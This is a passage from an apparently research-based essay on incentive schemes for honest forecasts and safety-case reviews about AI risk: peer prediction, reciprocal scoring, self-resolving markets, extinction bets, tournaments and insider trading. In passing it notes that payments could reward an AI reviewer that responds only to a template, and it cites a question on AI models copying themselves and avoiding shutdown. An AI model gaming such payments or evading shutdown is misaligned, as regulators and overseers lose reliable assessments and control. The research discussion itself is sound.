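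The method requires that nothing distinguishes the cases beforehand. If one developer has a much better reputation, a reviewer who finds its case weak may still expect her colleague to rank it first. Reviewers could also agree to rank the cases alphabetically, which the regulator can prevent by removing names and shuffling the files separately for each reviewer. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best case is adequate. So far the evidence comes from simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences, not from reviewers competing for pay.

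### Agreeing on the superficial

Even when agreement looks honest, it can be based on the wrong evidence. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which graders correctly judge an essay's overall quality 70% of the time and the quality of its writing 90% of the time. Two graders who assess overall quality agree on 58% of essays, while two who check only the writing agree on 82%. Correlated agreement pays for agreement above chance, which is 50% in both cases, so it would pay the second pair four times as much for less work. Reviewers of safety cases might similarly check only whether the document follows the usual template.

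Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking reviewers for their own opinion and for what a less careful reader would say, then paying more for information that the less careful reader would miss. This relies on experts knowing what non-experts believe. For instance, someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa probably also knows that most people would guess Florida. The assumption is less reliable for safety cases, where experts disagree about which flaws are obvious.

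If the reviewer is an AI system, the regulator can rerun it on the same case instead of hiring a second reviewer. In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson (2026) designs payments that compare repeated runs on one task with runs on new tasks. The payments reward verdicts that depend on the case, but they would also reward an AI reviewer that consistently responds to the template.

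### What happened when researchers tried it

Xi Alice Gao and colleagues ran the first test of peer prediction in 2014, with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of many rounds, players received one of two signals and chose which to report, and the researchers showed them what every combination of reports would pay. As Lehmann recounts, the players quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more than honesty. A control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy, but expert reviewers who know one another could coordinate too. Honest players had no research to do, so the experiment didn't test whether peer prediction encourages effort.

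The truth serum has a better record in online surveys, but most of these experiments didn't test its formula. Researchers told participants that a scoring system would reward honesty, without explaining how, which Lehmann calls the *intimidation method*. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. Some participants also read that researchers at MIT had helped to develop an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top third would earn an extra $0.50. These participants exaggerated less, and showing them their scores as they went along made little further difference.

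Two experiments compared what people said they would give to a good cause with what people gave when the money was real.

| Experiment | Real money | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, told that honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013), share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee (2010), share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

In Barrage and Lee's experiment, the message affected only women and inexperienced participants, so it may not work on a panel of experts. On more abstract questions, Philipp Schoenegger found that the message changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. The message can also be false, because honesty maximises a respondent's score only if the other respondents are honest and the method's other assumptions hold.

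One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments did test the scoring itself. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. The researchers showed them their truth-serum scores after each answer, without telling them that honesty would pay. As the survey went on, participants claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items.

The strongest evidence that such payments encourage research comes from *peer betting*, in which people bet on how many others will choose an answer. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2025) asked participants to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the right one. They could draw marbles from the right box as clues, but had to do an unpaid chore for each draw. Those who bet on the true answer did the most chores, those who bet on their peers did fewer, and those on fixed pay did the fewest. More clues led to better guesses.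 The researchers explained the payments fully and never hinted that honesty was best. In a second study, peer betting led 10% more people to admit breaking infection-control guidance, though participants said they understood the task less well. A very similar mechanism, the *Bayesian market*, did not affect honesty in a separate trial.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these mechanisms for policy yet. He also points out that a proper scoring rule still works if the sponsor checks only some of the answers. A regulator could ask each reviewer for the probability that a months-long audit would find the safety case adequate, then commission that audit for one case in ten, chosen at random after the reviewers have reported. If it pays ten times as much on the audited cases as it would if every case were audited, each reviewer does best by reporting honestly,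 whatever the other reviewers do. Decision markets that draw policies at random scale their payments in the same way. However, the reviewers are predicting the auditors' judgement, so they will repeat any mistake they expect the auditors to make.

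## Long-run and extinction forecasts

In the last example, the regulator could commission a real audit of one safety case in ten. It can't check a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 in the same way. The answer will come decades after governments have chosen their policies, and if AI does cause extinction, nobody will be alive to be paid for forecasting it correctly.

### Why payment after the event fails

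The wait for payment alone removes most of the incentive to forecast accurately. At 4% interest, a promise of $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $55 today, and most people who now forecast AI risk won't live to receive it.

The prospect of catastrophe also changes what a forecaster should report. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and pays for the answer when that quarter ends. The respondent gets her money only if the firm survives, so she should say zero. Extinction works the same way. Under the Brier payment, a forecaster who believes q, reports r and can collect only if humanity survives expects

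(1 − q)(1 − r²),

which is highest at r = 0 whatever she believes.

Smaller catastrophes cause smaller distortions. Suppose money would be worth only a fraction λ as much to her after the event. Under any strictly proper rule, her best report is then

r = λq / (λq + 1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening and expects money to be worth a tenth as much afterwards (λ = 0.1), she reports 1.1%. This bias is negligible for a question about a billion-dollar incident, which would leave λ close to 1, but not for a question about the death of a tenth of the world's population.

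*Mantic Monday 11/15* relays a reader's idea for shortening traders' wait for a payout. A market in 2095 would predict the answer for 2100, a market in 2090 would predict the 2095 price, and so on back to a market that opens tomorrow. No trader would tie up money for more than five years. But the chain doesn't help with extinction. A contract that pays only if everyone dies is worthless to its holder, so its price in 2095 should be zero. Traders in 2090 who foresee this will also price it at zero, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

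### Bets in which the doubter pays first

Two people betting on extinction can avoid the collection problem if the one who doubts it will happen pays now and the other repays a larger sum later if the world still exists. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

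If the worrier could otherwise borrow at an interest rate of i above inflation, the bet breaks even for him when the probability of doom is

1 − 100(1 + i)¹³ / 200.

The figure is 35% at an interest rate of 2%, and 6% at a rate of 5%. An observer therefore can't work out what either man believes without knowing what else he could do with the money.

Over longer periods, interest matters even more. Suppose a doubter lends $100 until 2100, and both sides use an interest rate of 2%. The fair repayment is $437 if extinction has a 1% chance and $461 if it has a 6% chance. Raising the interest rate by 0.07 percentage points would increase the repayment by as much.

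In a bet on extinction, the doubter pays the worrier now, and the worrier repays him later if the disaster hasn't happened. The worrier gains only by spending the money before the disaster, so the doubter can't ask him to set it aside to guarantee repayment. The doubter has to trust someone who expects to be dead by the repayment date to save for it. Such a bet lets people stake money on a large disagreement about the next few years, but it can't distinguish a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 6% chance.

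### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, a method in which payment doesn't depend on the outcome. A sponsor recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two separate groups. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The sponsor can therefore pay within days and ask about things nobody will ever observe, such as the risk of a billion-dollar incident under an audit law that the legislature never passes.

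The scheme pays for agreement, so forecasters need a reason to agree on the truth. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a large prize if they give the same number, and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. The sponsor can't tell them which number to choose, because she doesn't know the answer.

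Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. Suppose too that everyone who does the modelling expects others who do it to reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can no longer win by answering zero or 100 million, so they do the modelling as well. They don't need to know who the diligent forecaster is, and the argument holds for a million forecasters as well as for three.

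It holds because the prize requires everyone to agree, which gives Anna a veto. In practice, Karger, Monrad and colleagues pay for closeness to a median, and one person can't move a median much. If eleven people in a group of twelve say zero, the median is zero however hard the twelfth works, so the other group's best answer is also zero. Forecasters would have to believe that most of the other group will do the research.

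The paper's more general model assumes that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. Call the true answer θ. A forecaster who puts in effort e, at a cost of C(e), obtains an estimate of θ whose random error has a variance of 1/e. She then submits a forecast f, and her satisfaction is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the sponsor's prize for agreement. Her best forecast is

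f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π).

If her only information is her own research, and she expects the others to report their own results, both estimates equal her research result, so she reports it. The prize also makes her work harder. Her expected loss from error at precision e is (α + π)/e, so if each unit of precision takes the same effort, quadrupling α + π doubles the precision she aims for.

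The result changes if forecasters share a starting point. Suppose everyone starts at 100 million and her research suggests 500 million. She trusts the two equally, so her honest estimate is 300 million. But she expects the others to lean towards 100 million. If she cares equally about truth and agreement, she reports 233 million in equilibrium. If agreement matters nine times as much to her as truth, she reports 136 million. If she cares only about agreement, she and everyone else report 100 million. A bigger prize therefore pays for more research but can keep its findings out of the forecasts. This distortion is worst when evidence is weak compared with people's starting views, as it is for extinction.

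The sponsor can raise α for the billion-dollar question by paying part of the reward in 2031, based on what happened. The sponsor can't do this for extinction, so α there depends on how much the forecasters themselves care about the truth.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues identify four ways forecasters might fail to report honestly and carefully, and suggest safeguards against them. Each safeguard has a weakness when applied to AI risk.

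| What a forecaster might do | Proposed guard | Weakness for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for a bias she expects in the other group | Recruit people with known, strong records | Hardly anyone has a record on events decades away |
| Ignore evidence the other group may lack | Use large teams that share information freely | Teams can't find what a company keeps secret |
| Skip the research | Choose people who value their reputation, require visible contributions to discussion, and reward good explanations | AI systems can write plausible explanations |
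| Agree on answers with a friend in the other group | Keep membership anonymous, monitor reasoning, or add more groups | The field is small and many experts know one another |

They illustrate the benefit of large teams with an article in an obscure language. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But the person who finds it must also persuade about half her team before the median reflects it. An engineer who alone knows of a near miss earns more by leaving it out of her forecast. *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares this to a ban on insider trading, but much of what a sponsor wants to learn about AI risk is inside information.

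### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked ten questions about 30 June, less than four weeks away. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, oil and share prices, temperatures, and earthquakes. After exclusions, the study had 1,284 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys. For each quantity, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile estimates.

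The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered each group five $100 bonuses. In one group, the bonuses went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the control group, the researchers chose the winners at random. The superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for a prize based on the actual outcomes.

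The table gives each group's median error in control-group standard deviations. Zero is the control group's average, and lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

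On the 50th percentile, the reciprocal-scoring and outcome-scoring groups were practically tied (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal-scoring group beat the control group (p = 0.001). The median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey in the reciprocal-scoring group, 41 in the outcome-scoring group and 37 in the control group.

Across all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). But this measure sums each percentile's squared distance from the outcome, so it favours people who put all five percentiles close together over those who honestly report a wide range. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, which may explain the difference.

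Lehmann raises the more serious objection that no two groups in the experiment were predicting each other. Participants in the reciprocal group were predicting a more skilled panel, whose own prize depended on real outcomes. The experiment therefore suggests that people try about as hard to match trusted experts as to match reality, but it doesn't show what two panels will do when neither panel's prize depends on real outcomes.

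The second study did have two panels predict each other. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating US COVID-19 deaths. They made a baseline forecast, which assumed no sudden change of policy, and a forecast for each of 13 policies, which assumed the government adopted that policy immediately. They worked alone for four days, then shared their reasoning with teammates. Subtracting each policy forecast from the baseline gave the following ranking.

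| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020 (median forecast) |
|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, vaccine prize and contact tracing | 20,000 |
| Making and distributing free masks | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
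| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their answers were also consistent with one another. For example, the forecasters expected the short-term bundle to save fewer lives than the sum of about 65,000 for its three parts, because masks matter less when people stay at home.

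Nobody can check the policy forecasts directly, but the baseline forecasts were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by late September. Close agreement between two teams on what policies would do therefore doesn't guarantee that they have judged the pandemic itself well.

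In an anonymous survey, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average. Seven also said they treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's median "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four said they suspected the other team of bias, and three said they thought they knew something the other team didn't.

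Later research supports parts of the ranking. Sharma and colleagues' 2021 study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the panel ranked first among single policies. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that they asked about a stricter order than most places adopted. *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that even a perfect match with the research would prove little, since the forecasters might have found the leading paper and reported its results.

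### Markets that settle on their last forecast

In reciprocal scoring, the other group may know no more than the forecaster does. Srinivasan and colleagues instead score each forecaster against someone who has seen her forecast and many others. In their *self-resolving market*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and post their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The final k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them receives

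b [z ln(r/p) + (1 − z) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))],

where p is the forecast she found, r is her own and z is the last one. This is the payment from the logarithmic market scoring rule, averaged as if z were the true probability of Yes. If b is $100 and she moves the forecast from 10% to 25%, she gains $25.71 if the last forecast is 40% and loses $7.25 if it is 10%.

Suppose everyone except one earlier forecaster reports honestly. The last forecaster knows everything the earlier forecaster knows, and more. The earlier forecaster can't predict which way the additional evidence will push the last forecast, so her best guess of it is her own probability. The log score then rewards her for reporting that probability.

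A forecaster might still gain by lying to influence the last forecast. She earns more when the two forecasts agree that an outcome is nearly certain than when they agree that it is uncertain, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The k forecasters on a flat fee remove that reason. At least k people report after anyone who is paid by score, and if they bring enough new evidence, her lie barely affects the last forecast. The closing time is random, so no forecaster knows in advance that she will be paid a flat fee.

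The less informative the evidence is, the larger k must be. If all the forecasters have evidence as strong as in the earlier near-miss example, where the probabilities were 60% and 20%, the formula in Srinivasan and colleagues' proof guarantees honesty with k at 23. If the probabilities are 30% and 20%, it requires a k of about 660. These are upper limits, so fewer forecasters might be enough, but 660 is more than the number of people who study AI extinction risk closely.

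The proof also assumes that forecasters share a common prior and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction, because experts start from very different probabilities and mostly draw on the same published arguments. If 50 forecasters have read the same paper, their reports do little to reduce the effect of an earlier lie.

Without an outcome, nothing outside the market corrects the price. A trader who thinks everyone else is wrong gets paid only if later forecasters come to agree with her, whereas in an ordinary market she could wait for events to prove her right. Suppose the price is 30%, and she has excellent evidence that it should be 1%. With b at $100, she loses $78 if she moves the price to 1% and later forecasters move it back to 30%, so a widely shared error could last indefinitely.

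Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their market has other equilibria. Everyone could repeat the same number, though this pays nothing because nobody improves on the previous forecast, or everyone could swap the meanings of Yes and No. They consider both less plausible than honest reporting. Instead of closing the market at random, they suggest placing k trusted forecasters at the end, which gives everyone before them a reason to be honest. But the price then depends on their judgement, and the sponsor has to know whom to trust. They describe experiments as the most important next step.

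### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Experts and superforecasters disagreed in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes it look difficult to choose whom to trust. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's research director discusses the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The institute's published medians for extinction caused by AI were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

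Debate did little to close these gaps. Karger also cautions that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities, so all the figures could be too high or too low.

If a sponsor pays people to predict a panel's median forecast for extinction from any cause, the answer will be near 6% for the experts and near 1% for the superforecasters, so the choice of panel largely determines the forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues mention a less arbitrary variant, in which forecasters predict what each of several rival schools of thought would say. A sponsor could pay people for predicting the views of both worried and sceptical experts on AI, which would show who understands both sides but not which side is right.

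The institute also ran a follow-up with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic. Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments, but their forecasts hardly converged.

The researchers had hoped that conditional questions about the next few years would explain the disagreement. The groups were roughly 25 percentage points apart, and participants expected the best question resolving by 2030 to close only about one point of that gap. One such question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

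Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The definition of a very bad outcome was broader than extinction, but much of the disagreement seems to be about when AI would become dangerous.

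Some of the original tournament's near-term questions have since resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's 2025 review looked at three AI benchmarks and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual results a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, as it did that July. These results are a good reason to give more weight to the experts' forecasts of the speed of AI progress. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because the sceptics in the follow-up already expected very powerful AI this century and still put the risk at 0.1%.

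### Accuracy over decades

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get feedback in days instead of decades. They also advise trusting agreement-based scores only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict something checkable. In the 2021 experiment, the scores helped to predict events less than four weeks away. A panel that is accurate over four weeks may not be accurate over 75 years, and reciprocal scoring would reproduce its mistakes.

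A sponsor can't learn which panel to believe by waiting a few years. If extinction risk is spread evenly over time, a 6% chance by 2100 implies a 99.6% chance of surviving the next five years, and a 1% chance implies 99.9%. Surviving those five years would therefore be only very weak evidence for the lower forecast.

Researchers have a little evidence on longer forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. Short-range skill is therefore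 some indication of long-range skill, at least on these two subjects.

The researchers chose slow-moving subjects, in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance. The limitations they list include small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. They also checked how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts against events that didn't happen. The specialists' advantage grew if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. AI changes much faster than borders do, and there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

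A sponsor can still check whether a long-run forecast is internally consistent. Tetlock and colleagues note that an independent 1% risk each year compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who mistakenly add the yearly risks get 100%, and those who average them get 1%. If a forecaster gives AI a constant 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year but only a 1% chance by 2100, the sponsor can point out that the yearly figure implies about 7% by then and ask which estimate she believes.

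## Getting honest risk estimates from people with a stake

The people who know most about an AI model's dangers often work for the company that built it, and they may have a stake in what they report. An engineer may have a stake in the decision because she owns shares that will fall if her forecast leads the government to delay a release. If she can cause or prevent the event she forecasts, paying her according to what happens gives her a stake in the outcome. She may also have a stake in secrecy, because her employer would dismiss her for revealing what she knows, or because she can profit from it only while nobody else knows it.

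### Cancelling a stake in the decision

Suppose a government laboratory is spending six months testing whether a new model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. A regulator will delay the model's release if there is at least a 10% chance that the laboratory will find that it can. The regulator asks an engineer for her estimate. She believes the chance is 15% and would lose $20,000 on her shares if the release were delayed. Under the Brier payment with a $1,000 unit, reporting just under 10% costs her $2.50 on average and saves her $20,000. To remove her incentive to underreport, the unit would have to be $8 million if she believed 15% and $200 million if she believed 11%, and no unit is large enough for every belief above 10%.

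*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a *compensation rule*, under which the regulator pays the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the regulator's decision. Here a delay costs her $20,000, so the regulator adds $20,000 to her payment if it delays.

| Report (she believes 15%) | Expected Brier payment | Change in her shares | Compensation | Total |
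|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (honest) | $872.50 | −$20,000 | $20,000 | $872.50 |
| Just under 10% | $870.00 | $0 | $0 | $870.00 |

Because the decision no longer matters to her, she cares only about the score. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule for an expert with a stake has this form. Charging her $20,000 if the model is released would give her the same incentive to be honest, but she would refuse to take part unless someone could compel her. She may refuse even if she expects to be paid. If she thinks the regulator would approve the release without her forecast, she will join only if she ends up at least as well off as she would be under the decision she likes best.

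The regulator doesn't have to reveal its 10% threshold, because it can promise to make the adjustment after it decides, but it does have to know her stake. If it can only narrow each stake to a range $5,000 wide, and always uses the midpoint, Boutilier shows that she can gain at most $5,000 by lying. Under the Brier score, the unit would have to be about $5.6 million to ensure that she never lies across the threshold when she believes the risk is 13% or more. The two-sided bet with its kink at 10% does the same with payments of at most $150,000, because it concentrates the penalty where a lie could change the decision. She might still lie if she believed the risk was 11%, but it then matters little to the regulator which decision it takes.

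The regulator can estimate the value of an engineer's shares from her pay records. It would struggle to price her loyalty to colleagues, or another expert's conviction that a delay could save his children's lives. Compensation also becomes absurd when the expert is the developer, since a company that stands to lose $5 billion from a delay would have to receive $5 billion for admitting a danger. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests are small or already match the decision maker's. His model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. That assumption holds for the laboratory's finding but not for the billion-dollar incident, which audits might prevent.

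When a forecaster's stake is unknown, an auction can sometimes elicit both the stake and the forecast. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2018) presents such an auction for websites that choose which merchant's coupon to show, and extends it to other settings. Suppose two AI companies want a hospital contract, and a serious failure would cost the public $100 million. Company A values the contract at $30 million and knows its system has a 10% chance of failing. Company B values it at $26 million and knows its system has a 2% chance. The hospital subtracts the expected public cost from each value, which gives $20 million for A and $24 million for B. B wins, pays $20 million, the result for A, and owes another $100 million if its system fails, so its expected gain is $4 million. If A had won by claiming a 1% chance of failure, it would have paid $24 million plus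 an expected $10 million for a contract worth $30 million. The auction works only if the winner can pay for a failure, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

### When a forecaster can cause the harm

In 2003 the US Congress stopped a plan for prediction markets on events including terrorism, partly because members worried that terrorists would profit from their own attacks (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019, *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*). *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a payment rule *principal-aligned* if it never gives a forecaster a reason to make things worse for the sponsor.

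For a yes-or-no incident, this means that no report may earn more if the incident happens than if it doesn't. On the tangent-line graph, the difference between the two payments is the slope of the curve at the reported probability:

S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = G′(r).

The curve must therefore never slope upwards, but the Brier curve slopes upwards above 50%. A forecaster who reports 90% receives $990 if the incident happens and $190 if it doesn't. One who reports 100% and then causes the incident receives the full $1,000.

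The sponsor can fix this by deducting $1,000 from the Brier payment whenever the incident happens. If she reports 90%, she then earns $190 without an incident and loses $10 with one. If she reports 10%, she earns $990 or loses $810. Honesty is still her best strategy, because the deduction doesn't depend on her report. If the sponsor also paid her a flat fee of $1,000, she would never owe anything.

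The deduction doesn't work under a market scoring rule, which pays each trader her own score minus the previous trader's. It cancels out, so anyone who raises the probability profits if the incident happens. The sponsor has to pay every forecaster separately instead. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism can cost on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the problem. Boutilier finds that a market among experts with a stake in the decision also needs a subsidy that grows with the number of experts.

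The extra cost is hard to justify for the billion-dollar question. In the earlier market with a b of $15,000, a trader who pushes the probability from 10% to 99% gains about $34,400 if the incident happens, but anyone able to cause a billion dollars of damage could make more from the crime itself. The danger that a trader will cause the event is greater with the smaller, nearer events that make good early-warning questions. A single employee could make a company miss the deadline for a safety test, or leak a document that counts as a security breach.

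### Limiting the size of bets

Di and colleagues model two employees who trade on whether their own project will succeed. If working hard makes them better or worse off by an amount within a certain range, they work as they would have without the market and trade honestly. If they are indifferent to working hard, the market can distort both their work and their reports. A sponsor would therefore want to keep a trader's possible winnings too small to make changing the outcome worthwhile for her, and the simplest way is to limit the size of her position.

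A limit also restricts honest traders. PredictIt, a US political market, capped each position at $850. Suppose the price is 10 cents and a trader could do the near-miss research described earlier for $500. With $850, she can buy 8,500 Yes contracts if she finds a near miss or about 940 No contracts if she doesn't. Even if her trades don't move the price, she expects to make only about $340 from trading, which is less than the research costs, so she won't do it.

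*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that PredictIt's prices were less accurate in 2024 than those of exchanges without such a cap. Over the last month of the campaign, PredictIt's prices put Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidency at 53% on average, compared with 57% to 60% on the other exchanges. But this comparison covers only one election, and PredictIt would have looked more accurate if he had lost.

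Caps also limit how far one trader can push a price to influence a decision. Without a cap, a developer that wants to avoid audits could push the price in the $15,000 market from 10% to 5% at an expected cost of only $310. Another trader could expect to earn the same $310 by pushing it back, but would have to be confident that the developer was bluffing and had no reassuring information.

Researchers disagree about how well traders correct such pushes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises the reassuring evidence. In one model, manipulators make informed trading more profitable and can improve accuracy. Laboratory traders learned to discount biased orders, and documented attempts in real markets moved prices only briefly. But *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that a push can have a lasting effect if traders take the false price as information,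 especially in markets with few traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict caps on positions, while some newer platforms allow positions worth millions of dollars. Markets on AI questions are often thin, so the reassuring findings may not apply to them.

A trader can also change how a question resolves. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies people who bet on an asset's price and then trade the asset to move the figure that settles the bet. Similar manipulation is possible on the billion-dollar question. Its rules bar panel members from having a financial stake but let the panel rely on insurers' damage estimates, so an insurer that held Yes contracts could publish an estimate of $1.05 billion instead of $0.95 billion. The sponsor should exclude estimates from anyone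 who has traded on the question.

### Insiders who trade on secrets

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the trades, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts on events at OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Such patterns suggest inside knowledge but don't prove that any particular account had it.

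On 27 May 2026, US authorities charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with trading on confidential rankings of the year's most searched people. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that he allegedly risked $2.7 million and made $1.2 million. Under the legal theory in the case, trading for personal gain on secrets obtained through a position of trust is fraud. The rankings had nothing to do with AI risk, but the same theory would probably cover an engineer who traded on a hidden near miss. Outside auditors also learn such secrets, and in September *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described a case against an employee of a large accounting firm.

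Exchanges also impose penalties. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on his employer's videos. On 23 November 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a rule on what exchanges must report about many event contracts, replacing a set of staff letters. The rule makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). Its first requirements take effect in January 2027. A broader rule on prediction markets was still awaiting approval in late November, according to *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026).

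The case for letting insiders trade is that they know things other traders don't, and a ban keeps that knowledge out of the price. If an engineer buys contracts because she knows of a near miss, the price rises and the public learns that the danger is greater than it thought, without her revealing any documents.

One argument against letting insiders trade is that other traders lose money to them and may leave. The sponsor can cover those losses with a subsidy, but other problems remain. An insider can profit from her information only while it is secret, so she has a reason to delay reporting a danger to people who could fix it. Companies that fear leaks will tell fewer of their own staff about dangers. An insider can also often affect the outcome she is betting on.

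The known cases also do little to support the argument that insider trading informs the public. They mostly involve product launches and rankings that companies were about to announce anyway. The public would benefit far more from learning about a hidden near miss, but an insider would earn little by trading on it. In the $15,000 market, the engineer who moves the price from 10% to 25% expects to make about $1,400, and she would risk her job and possibly prosecution. A sponsor interested in AI risk loses little by banning insiders from trading, as long as insiders have another way to report what they know to the sponsor.

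### Charging developers for the risk they report

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes asking AI developers directly for risk estimates. Some AI disasters would cause more damage than the developer or any insurer could pay for, so the threat of lawsuits can't make developers careful enough. The government would therefore cover these losses and charge developers in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The fees would help pay for safety research.

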